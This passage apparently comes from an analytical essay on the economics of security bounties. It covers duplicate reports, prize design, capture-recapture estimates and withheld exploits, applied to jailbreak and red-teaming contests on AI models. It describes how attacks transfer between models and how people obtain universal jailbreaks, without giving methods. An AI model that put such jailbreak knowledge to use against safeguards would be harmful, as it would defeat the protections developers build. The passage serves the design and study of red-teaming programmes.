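Most of these people would soon stop searching. Each has a 10% chance of success and then a one-in-22 chance of being first, so the expected prize is about $114 for a search that costs $1,000. With free entry, only two people search. Each expects $1,250, and a third would reduce that to $833, which is less than the search costs. Coverage stays at 10% because the 20 who left added nothing to it.

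Real crowds probably fall between these extremes. If researchers split evenly among five independent tools, ten people search under free entry, two with each tool, and coverage is 41%.

| How people search | People searching | Expected finders | Coverage | Expected duplicates | Duplicates as a share of valid reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently, free entry | 22 | 2.2 | 90% | 1.3 | 59% |
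| All with one tool, before anyone leaves | 22 | 2.2 | 10% | 2.1 | 95% |
| With five tools, free entry | 10 | 1.0 | 41% | 0.6 | 59% |
| All with one tool, free entry | 2 | 0.2 | 10% | 0.1 | 50% |

Duplicates make up 59% of valid reports both when coverage is 90% and when it is 41%. Free entry brings each person's expected prize, V × coverage / s, down to about c, the cost of searching. The share of valid reports that win the prize is coverage / (sq), so it is about c / (qV), which is 40% here however much the searches overlap. (With one tool the share is 50%, because the number of entrants must be a whole number.) An organiser without records of what people tried therefore can't tell from the share of duplicates whether they are all trying the same thing.

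The same formula predicts that duplicates become more common when searching gets cheaper or prizes get larger. If a search costs half as much and is just as likely to succeed, more people join until only about 20% of valid reports earn anything.

### Why people look in the same places

Prizes can also draw researchers to the same target. Economists have studied this in patent races, where companies compete to make an invention that only one of them can patent. In Glenn Loury's 1979 model, each company ignores the effect of its research on its rivals' chances, and free entry brings in too many companies. Hugo Hopenhayn and Francesco Squintani found in *On the Direction of Innovation* that competition puts too many rivals on the most rewarding problems.

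A small example shows how this could happen with bounties. Suppose 20 researchers choose between two targets, each with one vulnerability that any researcher who searches has a 10% chance of finding. The organiser values a find on the first target twice as much, so it offers $20,000 there and $10,000 on the second. Nobody gains by switching once 18 people are on the first target and two are on the second. The chance that someone finds the vulnerability is then 85% on the first target and 19% on the second. With 13 people on the first and seven on the second, the chances would be 75% and 52%. The organiser would prefer this split, because it would lose 10 percentage points on the first target but gain 33 on the second, which matters half as much.

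Business stealing keeps researchers from splitting up this way. The eighteenth person on the first target has a 4.7% chance of winning but raises coverage by only 1.7 points. To get the better split, the organiser would have to raise the second prize to about $15,400, which is more than it would be if prizes were proportional to the value of the finds.

Researchers also switch programmes when a new one opens. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) studied rewards from 35 public programmes on HackerOne up to February 2016. Most programmes received a burst of reports within weeks of opening, followed by a long decline. Within a single programme, a researcher's chance of finding another bug fell faster than the total reward grew, so researchers usually did better to switch to another programme.

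In their simplest regression, each programme that opened in a given month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing programme that month. In the version that allows for lasting differences between programmes, the drop is largest for young programmes and disappears for those about 16 months old. Perhaps the researchers most attracted to new targets have left by then. The data don't show where any individual went, and other changes on the platform may have coincided with the openings. Still, the pattern fits Wang and colleagues' finding that veterans shifted towards Google's most valuable targets after it raised its rewards.

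People who work together can avoid some of this overlap. Cuevas, Hogan and colleagues (2021), in *Observations From an Online Security Competition and Its Implications on Crowdsourced Security*, interviewed members of the five highest-scoring teams in a 2019 competition with more than 18,000 active teams. These teams divided the problems by specialty, which reduced duplicated work even among people who had never met. Their task was easier to divide than a search for jailbreaks, because the organisers had sorted the problems into categories such as cryptography and forensics. Rivals for a single prize also have good reason not to reveal where they have looked.

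### Duplicates on bounty platforms

Cuevas and colleagues cite earlier work that put duplicates at 30% to 40% of submissions. Data from the platform Bugcrowd show that the share depends heavily on whether one divides by all reports or only by valid ones.

*The Simple Economics of an External Shock* (Zrahia, Gandal and colleagues, 2022) compares reports submitted to Bugcrowd from March to May in each year from 2017 to 2021. Bugcrowd's paid programmes normally pay only the first finder of a bug, but later finders get points that help them qualify for private programmes. In the spring of 2020, pandemic lockdowns and job losses gave many people more time to search.

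| March to May | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reports | 21,157 | 53,098 | 30,955 |
| Valid reports | 9,525 | 25,864 | 10,195 |
| Distinct vulnerabilities | 3,444 | 4,232 | 3,821 |
| Duplicates as a share of valid reports | 64% | 84% | 63% |
| Duplicates as a share of all reports | 29% | 41% | 21% |

Valid reports rose by 172% in 2020, but the number of distinct vulnerabilities rose by only 23%, about the same as the year before. Public programmes, which anyone can join, account for most of the overlap. They received about 12,000 more valid reports than in 2019, but the number of distinct vulnerabilities rose by only 36. In private programmes, valid reports roughly doubled and distinct vulnerabilities rose by about a third, but the number of active private programmes also nearly doubled, so researchers had more places to look.

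On Bugcrowd, the average payment per valid report, including duplicates that earn nothing, fell by 66% in 2020, to $122. Most of the fall came from the growth in duplicates, and the rest from smaller payments for the reports that earned money. The free-entry model predicts something like this when people's time becomes less valuable, because more of them search until the average payment falls to match their lower costs.

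Cash can't explain all of the crowding, because much of it happened in Bugcrowd programmes that offer only points. The share of valid reports that were the first to describe a vulnerability fell by 70% in those programmes, compared with 30% in programmes that paid money. Newcomers may have started in the points-only programmes to earn invitations to private ones, which are less crowded.

Bugcrowd had no comparison group untouched by the pandemic, but the drop in reports in 2021 supports the link. People who joined in spring 2020 sent 89% fewer reports a year later, compared with drops of 43% to 62% for earlier groups of newcomers. Some had probably gone back to work, while others may have given up after earning nothing. Zrahia and colleagues estimate that researchers could have found more than twice as many distinct vulnerabilities in 2020 if companies had opened enough new programmes to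 keep the share of duplicates at its usual level. That would have required newcomers skilled enough to find bugs on new targets and companies able to check and fix them all.

Maillart and colleagues are more optimistic about large crowds. In their data, a programme with twice as many researchers had slightly more than twice as many rewarded bugs. But programmes with more bugs to find may attract more researchers, and because the data came from rewards, they presumably leave out people who found nothing or sent only duplicates. The Bugcrowd figures better show what happens when more people search the same targets, because they include duplicates and a sudden increase in the number of searchers.

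### How often someone else finds the same flaw

The share of duplicates in a set of reports can differ greatly from the rediscovery rate, which is the probability per unit of time that someone else independently finds a given vulnerability after the first person has. If researchers report nine vulnerabilities once each and a tenth 11 times, only 10% of the vulnerabilities have been rediscovered, but half of the reports are duplicates.

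Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, estimated how often vulnerabilities are rediscovered, using more than 2,600 from Chrome, Firefox, Android and the encryption library OpenSSL, nearly all of high or critical severity. They counted a vulnerability as rediscovered if at least two different parties had reported it. The rate was 12.7% overall, 10.8% in Chrome, 14% in Firefox and 21.9% in Android. In OpenSSL, 2 of 57 vulnerabilities were rediscovered. In Chrome and Android, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report.

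Those figures probably underestimate how often people eventually rediscover a flaw. Once a flaw is public, hardly anyone has a reason to report it again, so Herr and colleagues could see only the rediscoveries that came before then. They did count bugs that both an outsider and Google's own automated testing found, because attackers can use similar tools. Earlier estimates were lower, including just under 8% for Microsoft products and 4.6% for Chrome.

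RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017) used a private collection of about 200 exploits dating from 2002 to 2016. An exploit here is code that takes advantage of a flaw the software's maker has not yet publicly fixed. In a typical year, outsiders discovered and disclosed about 5.8% of the flaws behind the exploits still in the collection. The figure was less than 1% over 90 days and 40% over the full 14 years.

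In a second calculation, RAND estimated that an exploit survives for 6.9 years on average before its flaw becomes public. If the risk is the same every year, about 13% become public each year, more than twice the other figure. The two estimates use different methods, and the lifespan estimate covers only 127 of the exploits, so the yearly rate for this collection is quite uncertain. RAND also couldn't detect when another group had found the same flaw and kept it secret.

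RAND suggests that rediscovery was rare in its collection partly because private exploit developers and people who intend to publish look for different flaws and use different techniques. It adds that several people could find even a deeply buried flaw if they all searched the same way. How long a find stays exclusive therefore depends on how hard the flaw is to find, how many people are searching, and how similar their methods are.

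### Reports from people using the same AI tools

By 2026, many people were searching for flaws with similar AI models. In May, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*, Linux creator Linus Torvalds said AI-assisted reports had made the kernel's security mailing list almost unmanageable because of "enormous duplication due to different people finding the same things with the same tools".

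Other maintainers discussed the problem on the oss-security mailing list. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Greg KH (2026) wrote that different groups were reporting the same kernel issue within the few days it took to release a fix. One participant he quoted argued that if a language model has found a vulnerability, maintainers should assume the public already knows about it.

In the same discussion, Bagnall (2026) estimated that "maybe a third" of valid security bugs in the file-sharing software Samba were reported more than once. If each of those bugs was reported exactly twice, duplicates would make up a quarter of all valid reports. Bagnall's figure is much higher than the 12.7% that Herr and colleagues found, but it is one developer's impression of one project. He also noticed that the invalid reports were all wrong in different ways, so the tools' results may overlap more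 on real bugs than on mistakes.

ROI AI (2026), writing to the list from a sales address, disagreed. It had seen little evidence of duplicates, and none of the dozen or so reports it had sent to one major project had yet come back as invalid or a duplicate. Twelve reports in a row without a duplicate would happen about 3% of the time if a quarter of reports were duplicates, and 28% of the time if one in ten were. The project may not have checked all the reports yet. A first finder also doesn't necessarily hear about later duplicates, so there could have been several of ROI AI's reports that it didn't know about.

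Shared tools are a plausible explanation for the duplicates, but cheaper tools also bring in more people, which would increase duplication even if they all searched differently. Maintainers could begin to separate these causes by asking reporters which tools they used, then comparing how often findings overlap between users of the same tool and between users of different tools.

### When two jailbreaks are the same

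All these software figures depend on someone deciding which reports describe the same flaw, and even experts find that hard. Herr and colleagues first relied on the duplicate labels in Chrome's bug database, but corrected their figures after checking the reports by hand. In one case, the database listed two reports as duplicates of a Chrome bug, but one was about unrelated software and nobody could reproduce the other.

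With jailbreaks, people can disagree more about what counts as a separate find. Suppose an organiser receives 12 working prompts. It might count 12 finds if it compares their wording, six if it counts each combination of a model and a forbidden behaviour once, or two if it decides that the prompts all rely on two underlying weaknesses. The share of duplicates in the same set of prompts would then be zero, 50% or 83%.

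Gray Swan's 2025 rules let a participant score once for each pair of model and behaviour, and the participant could use the same method every time. A method that worked for nine behaviours on each of ten models would count 90 times. If the shared pool paid $5 per success, as in an example in the rules, that method would earn the participant $450. The rule applied to each person separately, so two participants could both score with the same method.

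Gray Swan set a stricter test for over-refusals, cases in which a model refuses a harmless request. Each participant's examples had to be "meaningfully distinct" from one another, even if they involved different models or behaviours. This stops people from earning more by sending trivial variations, but someone has to judge which differences are meaningful.

Testing whether attacks transfer from one model to another can help identify shared weaknesses. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST, the US standards agency, describes such tests after a Gray Swan competition in which more than 400 people attacked 13 models. Researchers found families of attacks that often worked across models and scenarios, possibly because the models share weaknesses in how they follow instructions. Attacks that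 succeeded against the more robust models were especially likely to work on the less robust ones, but transfer in the other direction was weaker.

Someone who breaks a robust model may be able to break several weaker ones with little extra work, so a count of successes can exaggerate how many discoveries people have made. Each success is still useful to the company that develops the weaker model, because it has a problem to fix whether or not the same attack works elsewhere.

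Transfer alone doesn't settle whether two finds are the same. Two attacks can work on the same models for different reasons, or exploit one weakness but be worded so specifically that neither works outside the model it was designed for. A more direct test is to fix the weakness behind one attack and see whether the other still works. The result depends on how broad the fix is, and broader fixes would make more of the reports look like duplicates. If retraining blocks only the exact wording of the first attack, the second will survive and appear to be a separate find.

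If an organiser pays for every new wording, researchers can earn more by splitting one discovery into several reports. If it pays only for new weaknesses, it can save money by calling reports duplicates, and a researcher who never sees the earlier report can't check. It would help to publish a definition of novelty in advance and have someone independent review disputed cases. The organiser could also keep separate counts for payment and for research, so that an easily enforced payment rule doesn't determine its estimate of how many weaknesses there are.

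### What an organiser can learn from duplicates

Duplicate reports cost money to triage, but they also contain information. A second report can confirm that a jailbreak works for someone other than its first finder, which is useful when a model's output varies by chance. It may also demonstrate the jailbreak more clearly or show that it works on more models.

ROI AI argued that duplicates help organisers decide what to fix first, and a simple calculation supports this. Suppose half of all weaknesses are easy, with a 20% chance that any one researcher finds them, and half are hard, with a 2% chance. If ten researchers search independently and exactly one reports a weakness, there is a 62% chance that it is easy. If two or more report it, the chance is 97%. Ten equally capable attackers would have about an 87% chance of finding a weakness with duplicate reports, compared with 62% for a weakness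 that only one researcher reported. The organiser should usually fix weaknesses with duplicate reports first, unless one reported only once would do considerably more harm.

Duplicate reports are weaker evidence that a flaw is easy to find by other methods if the researchers all used the same tool. But if that tool is public, attackers can use it too, so the duplicates are still a warning. This reasoning wouldn't apply if the researchers had special access that attackers lack, such as an early copy of a model.

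Duplicates can even help estimate how many weaknesses nobody has found. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching and marking some animals, releasing them, and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Aggarwal and Singh, in *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery*, explain how the security expert Dan Geer applied this method, called capture–recapture, to software. If the first group of researchers finds n₁ vulnerabilities, the second finds n₂, and they have m in common, the estimated total is

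N = n₁ × n₂ / m

When two groups search for weaknesses, a small overlap between their findings suggests that many are still undiscovered. Suppose one group finds 20 weaknesses and another finds 15, including 10 that the first group also found. The second group found half of the first group's weaknesses. If it also found half of all weaknesses, there are 30 in total. The groups have found 25 between them, so about five remain. If they had only three in common, the same calculation would give a total of 100, of which they would have found 32, leaving about 68.

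The method assumes that the groups search independently and that every weakness is equally easy to find. If some are easier than others, both groups tend to find the easy ones, and the estimate is too low. For example, if there are 100 weaknesses and each group finds 60% of the easy half and 5% of the hard half, each finds about 33 on average, with 18 in common. The formula then gives a total of about 58. Together the groups have found about 47, so an organiser would think that only 11 remained when there were really 53. If both groups used the same tools, the error would be larger.

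The estimate also depends on recognising when two finds are the same. In the example with 10 weaknesses in common, wrongly treating five of those pairs as different finds would double the estimated total from 30 to 60. For jailbreaks, this may be a more serious problem than the assumption of independence. An organiser could calculate the total under both a strict and a loose definition of sameness, and rely on neither result if the two differed widely.

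Aggarwal and Singh also describe a method that doesn't need duplicates. If researchers make two equally thorough searches, and the organiser removes the flaws found in the first before the second begins, the estimated original total is n₁² / (n₁ − n₂). With 80 finds and then 60, this gives 320. Companies running bounties do fix flaws as reports arrive, but researchers' effort rarely stays constant. If half the researchers had left for a newer programme before the second search, it might have produced only 30 finds, and the estimate would have fallen to 128 even though the software was no safer.

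Capture–recapture works only if the second finder sends a report. When an organiser pays only the first finder, anyone who suspects they are too late has little reason to report. The overlap then looks smaller than it is, so the estimate of what remains undiscovered is too high. Tools that warn researchers about a duplicate before they submit it, such as Immunefi's, can have the same effect. They reduce triage work, but the organiser loses evidence of the second find unless the platform records who received the warning.

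## Paying one finder or several

An organiser that pays only the first finder can offer a larger prize from the same budget, but later finders then have little reason to report. Economists who study how to divide prize money often recommend a single prize, but their argument depends on assumptions about costs, risk and the value of a second report, some of which are doubtful for jailbreaks.

### The argument for a single prize

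In 2001, Benny Moldovanu and Aner Sela asked how an organiser should divide a fixed sum to get the most effort. In their model, the contestant who puts in the most effort takes first prize, the next takes second prize, and so on. Each contestant knows only their own ability. A single prize produces the most total effort, on average, if each further unit of effort is no harder for a contestant than the one before (linear or concave costs). If each unit is harder than the one before (convex costs), several prizes can produce more.

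Suppose three researchers compete for $20,000, and a unit of effort costs each of them between $0.50 and $1 depending on ability, with every value equally likely. Replacing the single prize with two prizes of $10,000 cuts expected total effort by 15%. A researcher whose cost is $0.50 does 60% less, because coming second now pays as well as coming first. A researcher in the middle of the range does about 40% more, and one whose cost is $0.90 does over four times as much. But the weaker researchers were doing so little before that their extra effort doesn't offset the reduction from the stronger ones.

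Now suppose cost rises with the square of effort, so working twice as hard costs four times as much. With the same range of abilities, the two equal prizes raise expected total effort by about 4%. Each extra hour costs a researcher more than the one before, so the organiser gets more for its money by drawing a few hours from other people than by drawing even more from the ablest researcher.

Convex costs seem plausible for jailbreak contests. Someone who gives up hourly paid work may lose the same amount for each hour, but most researchers on HackerOne work part time, and the twentieth hour in a week of evenings is probably harder to fit in than the first. Even so, the gain from a second prize in this example is small.

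For an organiser that cares about coverage, Gersbach and colleagues found that a single prize gives the highest chance of a find for a fixed maximum payout. A second prize goes unclaimed whenever only one person succeeds, so the money set aside for it attracts fewer searchers than it would as part of the first prize. In the earlier free-entry example, each search costs $1,000 and has a 10% chance of success:

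| Reward | People who search | Coverage | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prize of $25,000 | 22 | 90% | $22,500 |
| $12,500 for each of the first two finders | 16 | 81% | $16,250 |
| One prize of $19,700 | 16 | 81% | $16,050 |

Gersbach and colleagues also showed that the single prize isn't always best for the organiser after subtracting payouts. In the table, dividing the $25,000 saves about $6,300 on average and lowers coverage by nearly nine percentage points. The saving outweighs the lost coverage if the organiser values a find at less than about $72,000.

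But the organiser could save as much by offering a smaller single prize, as the last row shows. Free entry leaves researchers with almost no profit, so the expected total payment depends on how many people search and hardly on how the organiser divides the money. In this model, dividing the prize helps only an organiser that has set the total too high and can't reduce it. The comparison assumes that nobody learns of a rival's success before deciding whether to search.

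The number of prizes that attracts the most people also depends on what contestants know about their own ability. Gersbach and colleagues contrast their model with two earlier ones in which contestants also choose only whether to enter. Several equal prizes attract the most people when contestants already know how good their entries will be, and a single prize does when they find out only after entering. Someone who knows they are the third-best entrant has no reason to compete for a single prize, but might try if they didn't know. A single prize may therefore discourage experienced researchers who know their rank more than beginners.

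### Risk, resentment and newcomers

In these models, researchers care only about their average profit. In the example with one $25,000 prize, each of the 22 searchers has a 90% chance of finding nothing, a 5.9% chance of finding the vulnerability after someone else does, and a 4.1% chance of winning. At least 21 of them lose $1,000 each. Someone who can't afford that loss may decide not to search even if the average profit is good.

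Sharing the prize among all finders protects researchers against the 5.9% chance of losing the race, but not against the much larger risk of finding nothing. Paying for partial results or paying people before they start would help more. Google gives some of its best researchers grants in advance, so it bears the risk of a fruitless search. The grants also compensate researchers for time they spend on duplicates. Google has to choose whom to fund, so beginners without a record are the least likely to benefit.

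Unpaid duplicates also cause resentment, as Omer Akgul and colleagues documented in their 2023 research on bug hunters. In the free-entry example, about 59% of valid reports earn nothing, although the people who sent them may have worked as hard and as well as the winners. This resentment matters little to the organiser of a one-off contest, but a standing programme needs people to come back. Anthropic posted two prizes in its public challenge and then paid four teams. That decision may have earned some goodwill for later programmes, but it came too late to affect effort in that challenge.

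A beginner who loses this year may become an expert next year, a benefit that a model of a single contest leaves out. Fredrikson told Kahn that Gray Swan's community had grown to about 15,000 people but would be shrinking if the company hadn't worked hard to keep them engaged. He also thinks that an undergraduate from a non-technical field could become fairly competent without years of experience. If so, an organiser has reason to pay some people who can't yet beat the experts.

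An organiser can recover some of what it loses when it ignores later finders, without paying for every duplicate. Google, GitHub and Tesla have made exceptions to their usual rule for duplicates, for example when a later report provides new information. These exceptions reward finders who give a better demonstration or identify more affected systems, but not those who only repeat what the organiser already knows.

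### Why paying for duplicates invites false ones

If an organiser pays $1,000 for every valid report, a finder who reports the same flaw through five accounts collects $5,000. Dividing a fixed $1,000 equally among all reports limits the organiser's cost but still rewards reporting through extra accounts. Suppose two people have found a flaw, so each would receive $500. If one adds a report from a second account, that person receives $667 and the honest finder $333.

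To prevent this, the organiser has to reduce the total payment as reports accumulate. Two reports from the same person must earn no more than one would, so each additional report has to cut the payment per report at least in half. Starting from $1,000, the payment per report would fall to at most $500 with two reports, $250 with three, $125 with four and $62.50 with five. If payments fall more slowly, a finder gains by reporting twice for at least some number of rivals.

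This makes the rule safe but not very attractive. Five finders together receive $312.50, less than a third of what a lone finder would earn. The organiser could give the whole $312.50 to one of them by lottery, so that someone gets a noticeable sum, but the average payment would be the same and luck would matter more.

An organiser running a standing bounty also can't know how many people will report a flaw until the flaw is fixed. It must either make the first finder wait or pay some money at once and more later. If it pays the first finder $1,000 immediately and divides another $1,000 equally among all reports when the fix is ready, a second finder who files nine reports takes $900 of the later payment and leaves $100 for the first.

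Google usually pays only the first person to report a flaw, which avoids these complications. This rule makes abuse harder and the first finder's reward certain, although honest finders who report later get nothing. Identity checks would make shared rewards harder to abuse, but they can't stop a finder from asking friends to submit the same flaw.

### How Code4rena divides its prize money

Code4rena runs timed contests to find flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. A contest has a closing date, so Code4rena can count the duplicates before it pays anyone. According to Code4rena's *Awarding*, if k people report the same severe flaw, each receives

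10 × 0.85^(k−1) / k

shares of the prize pool. A flaw of medium severity earns shares by the same formula with 3 in place of 10. Code4rena's *Historical info* shows that the platform previously used a factor of 0.9, which gave three finders of a severe flaw 2.70 shares each. The last column of the table halves the payment with every extra report.

| Reports of a severe flaw | Shares each at 0.85 | Total shares at 0.85 | Shares each at 0.9 | Shares each with halving |
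|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 4.25 | 8.50 | 4.50 | 5 |
| 3 | 2.41 | 7.23 | 2.70 | 2.50 |
| 4 | 1.54 | 6.14 | 1.82 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 1.04 | 5.22 | 1.31 | 0.63 |

Cantina's *Prize-pot Distribution* gives the same amounts for two and three finders as the older Code4rena formula. On both platforms, a flaw that many people find earns less in total than one that a single person finds. Code4rena's judges also choose the best report of each flaw, and that report earns 30% more than the others, so a lone finder receives 13 shares instead of 10. In one of Code4rena's worked examples, the only finder of a severe flaw earns about $4,800, while most finders of another severe flaw, which drew 19 reports, earn $17 or less.

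Such a large difference gives researchers a good reason to look where others aren't, which could reduce crowding around the target with the biggest prize. Giving the bonus to the best report also rewards the quality of the explanation, since someone who finds a flaw late can still earn it. Reports that understate a flaw's severity may get only a quarter, a half or three quarters of the usual payment.

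The formula stops a lone finder from gaining by reporting twice, because two reports earn a total of 8.5 shares before the bonus, compared with 10 for one. But as Drastic Watermelon (2025) pointed out in *The Sybilooor's Guide to Audit Competition Math*, this protection fails when somebody else has also found the flaw. If one other person has reported it, a single report earns 4.25 shares and two earn a total of 4.82. The extra report cuts the payment for each report by 43%, but the cut would have to be at least half to make cheating unprofitable. The honest finder, who has only one report, loses the full 43%.

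A finder usually doesn't know whether anyone else has found the flaw. Suppose they think that at most one other person has. Under the older factor of 0.9, reporting twice paid on average only if they were at least 53% sure that the other person had it. The newer factor raised that threshold to 73%, and the 30% bonus raises it to about 89% if judges are equally likely to choose any of the reports. Code4rena's changes have therefore weakened the incentive for false reporting but not removed it.

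Judging reports while the contest is still open removes much of the risk. A finder who learns that their report already has duplicates can submit another duplicate knowing that it will probably pay. Withholding this information until the contest closes would restore the risk but slow feedback to participants. Drastic Watermelon concluded that the mathematics alone doesn't prevent large-scale cheating, and that audit contests work mainly because such cheating is difficult in practice and many researchers value their reputation.

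Code4rena reserves a tenth of its main pool for whoever finds the most flaws with fewer than five reports, and another tenth for whoever finds the most valid flaws overall. Severe flaws count for more towards both prizes. Searching an unpopular part of the code can help someone win the first prize, and checking all the code thoroughly can help with the second.

Code4rena also ran a separate contest to deal with duplicates from automated tools. Bots competed in the first hour of each audit. The platform paid for the best reports, shared the winning one with everyone and excluded the flaws it listed from the main contest, so human researchers had no reason to write them up. Code4rena has since stopped accepting bot reports, but the idea could suit AI programmes in which many people use the same model to search for flaws.

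### What Gray Swan's mixture of prizes rewarded

Jailbreak contests often combine several rules. Gray Swan divided the $171,800 for its 2025 challenge in attacking agents as follows:

| Prize | Total | What it encouraged |
|---|---|---|
| Rankings by number of successes, with speed breaking ties | $86,000 | Sustained work on many models and behaviours |
| Pools divided in proportion to successes | $45,000 | Further successes by people with no chance of a high rank |
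| $300 for the first person to break a model on every behaviour released in a round | $25,800 | Speed and completeness |
| $500 each for the 20 people who found the most over-refusals | $10,000 | Testing whether models were too cautious |
| $100 each for the first 50 newcomers to succeed | $5,000 | Trying for the first time |

The rankings paid up to 100 people, which gave those outside the top few a reason to continue. New behaviours appeared in four rounds, so latecomers could still compete for prizes in the later rounds. Only the first 15,000 successes counted towards the shared pools, so each of those was worth at least $1, but people who worked slowly might earn nothing from the pools.

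Gray Swan (2025) reported about 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts and paid 161 of its thousands of participants, possibly in part because participants had to earn $100 in total to be paid, though smaller amounts carried over to future contests. A pool that appears to reward everyone can therefore leave most people unpaid. The ten highest-ranked participants received about $53,700, or 31% of the money, for 14% of the successes.

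The top five all finished with 924 successes, so speed decided their order. That is 21 models times 44 behaviours, so they had probably broken nearly everything available. An organiser that wants to distinguish the best researchers needs targets that at least some of them can't break. Total earnings also didn't follow rank, as the person in fourth place received $9,262 and the overall winner $7,332. The other prizes evidently mattered more to the leaders than the $1,000 to $2,000 each received for their final rank.

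Kahn reports that the October 2026 relaunch has $300,000 in total prize money but doesn't say how Gray Swan divides it, so it's unclear whether the same mixture applies. The new Arena does more for beginners, with easier challenges between major contests and certificates to show their skills. Top performers can also be invited to work on real tests. The rules require a human to direct each agent under test, and Gray Swan bars anyone who ignores a misbehaving agent. This gives participants a reason to supervise their agents, since they could lose access to future prizes as well as the current one.

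Smaller changes to the rules can encourage different work. In Gray Swan's 2024 contest, the bounty for breaking a model rose from $1,000 to $2,000 for the last five models still unbroken, which rewarded persistence with the hardest targets. Gray Swan's *DEF CON 33* challenge offered four prizes of $250 for creative attacks and explicitly didn't reward speed. Another Gray Swan challenge required an attack to succeed in every test case, which encourages researchers to make an attack reliable before submitting it. About 7% of submissions succeeded. If there were five independent cases, an attack that works 60% of the time would pass all five 8% of the time, while one that works 95% of the time would pass 77% of the time.

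Other companies have divided their prizes more simply. CrowdStrike offered one prize in each of three rounds, worth $10,000, $20,000 and $70,000, so most of the money depended on winning the last round. MSRC's *Announcing the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2024) lists prizes of $4,000, $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000 for the top four teams. Cato Networks promised $10,000 to each of the first three people to compromise a workflow protected by its AgentSense tool, according to TechRadar's *This security company is offering $10,000*. The second and third finders would earn as much as the first, but Cato could pay $30,000 to learn of a single weakness if all three used the same method.

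### Paying for a more complete or better-proven find

An organiser can also vary the reward with the quality of a single find. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues), a later paper on Anthropic's safeguards, describes bounties that rose with how many of eight forbidden questions an attack got the model to answer. The maximum bounty was between $25,000 and $35,000, depending on the round. The pass mark was again half an unguarded model's score.

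For its later tests, Anthropic raised the maximum reward to $35,000 and added a multiplier of 1.05 for each additional "strong pass", an answer with at least 75% of the detail that an unguarded model would give. If the multiplier compounds, eight of these answers would increase a reward by about 48%. This gives researchers a reason to improve answers that already meet the basic standard, which the original invited programme did not.

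Anthropic also moved money from partial successes to universal jailbreaks, which gives researchers more reason to extend a partial method. In an invented example, a researcher has a method that answers five of eight questions, and extending it to all eight would take $5,000 worth of work with a 30% chance of success. If Anthropic paid $4,375 per question, completing the set would add $13,125 to the reward, or $3,938 on average, so the researcher would stop at five. If it paid $5,000 for five questions and $35,000 for eight, completing the set would add $9,000 on average, so the researcher would continue.

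To encourage more ambitious attempts, Anthropic cut the reward for a partial success from $21,875 to $5,000. People who doubt that they can find a universal jailbreak now have less reason to start, because they would earn less if they only partly succeeded. It's hard to tell how well the change worked, because Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions and began giving participants the grading criteria for practice questions. Cunningham and colleagues say that providing practice material improved the quality of submissions.

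The second Generative Red Team challenge (GRT-2), held at the hacker convention DEF CON, paid for evidence that a model's published description was wrong. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, published an account by the winner of the grand prize for best single submission. CSET explains that participants tested a language model against its model card, which describes what the model can do and where it falls short. The card claimed, for example, that the model would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about members of minority groups.

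One harmful answer wouldn't disprove that claim, because a model that refuses 95% of such questions will still give at least one harmful answer to 20 of them about 64% of the time. A researcher would need roughly 150 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting that the true rate is only 90%, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. On the second day, the organisers added a top reward tier that required a substantial flaw and hundreds of samples showing that the flaw was statistically significant.

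The winner first submitted eight prompts that made the model give false legal information. The judges said the report was promising but asked for 20 different prompts, and the winner added 12 more. The final report showed that the model would give legal advice and invent legal documents. In response, the organisers added a warning about professional advice to the model card. Because the judges gave feedback before deciding, the winner could improve an incomplete report without risking the whole reward, but the judges had to read the same work more than once.

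GRT-2's rule encourages researchers to document a general pattern of failure, whereas a prize for the first successful prompt would encourage them to submit it and move on. Researchers still choose their own prompts, so a high failure rate in a report doesn't show how often ordinary users would encounter the problem. The organiser could check this by drawing its own sample of questions from the same category before deciding how much the flaw is worth.

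## When a finder keeps an exploit back

An organiser pays only for what finders report. A finder who withholds a working exploit leaves the weakness open to anyone else who discovers it.

### Reasons for not reporting

Some finders wait because they expect a higher prize, and others save a method for a later round, perhaps because somebody else has already won the current one. A finder with a partial success may keep it while trying to extend it, since reporting it could prompt the organiser to close the gap. Some sell the exploit or use it themselves. Others report nothing because they object to the organiser's terms, even if they have no other plans for the method. The right remedy depends on the motive. A larger prize may persuade a finder who would otherwise sell, but the hope of a larger prize also leads others to wait.

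Coordinated disclosure differs from withholding, though the two can look alike, because the finder tells whoever can fix the flaw and only the public has to wait. In kernelCTF, a programme that pays for exploits of the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), Google recommends that researchers publish their exploit code 30 days after the flaw becomes public, so that companies have time to install the fix. The kernel's maintainers have already received the report by then.

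Finders may reject an organiser's terms because they don't trust it to pay. *Enter the Hydra* (Breidenbach, Daian and colleagues, 2018) describes a standoff in which the organiser won't pay before seeing the exploit, while the finder fears that it won't pay afterwards. Legal risk is another obstacle. According to *Crowdsourcing from Hackers*, an economic model of bounties, the drone maker DJI once threatened legal action against someone trying to report a flaw through its own programme.

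Many organisers therefore promise not to sue people who test in good faith. In the *Crowdsourcing from Hackers* model, this promise can reduce the bounty needed, because reporting becomes legally safer than misuse. That advantage disappears if the wording is so broad that it also protects people who misuse what they find. Amazon asks participants to include account details in their test traffic, which makes good-faith testers easier to tell apart from people who intend misuse. Confidentiality terms can also deter finders, especially those who want to publish.

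Someone who won't report a method can still claim to have a universal jailbreak. The claim attracts attention whether or not it is true, and outsiders can't check it without seeing the method. The finder could publish a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, which would later prove that they had written the method down by that date. Someone whom both sides trust would still have to test whether the method worked.

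### The rule for waiting

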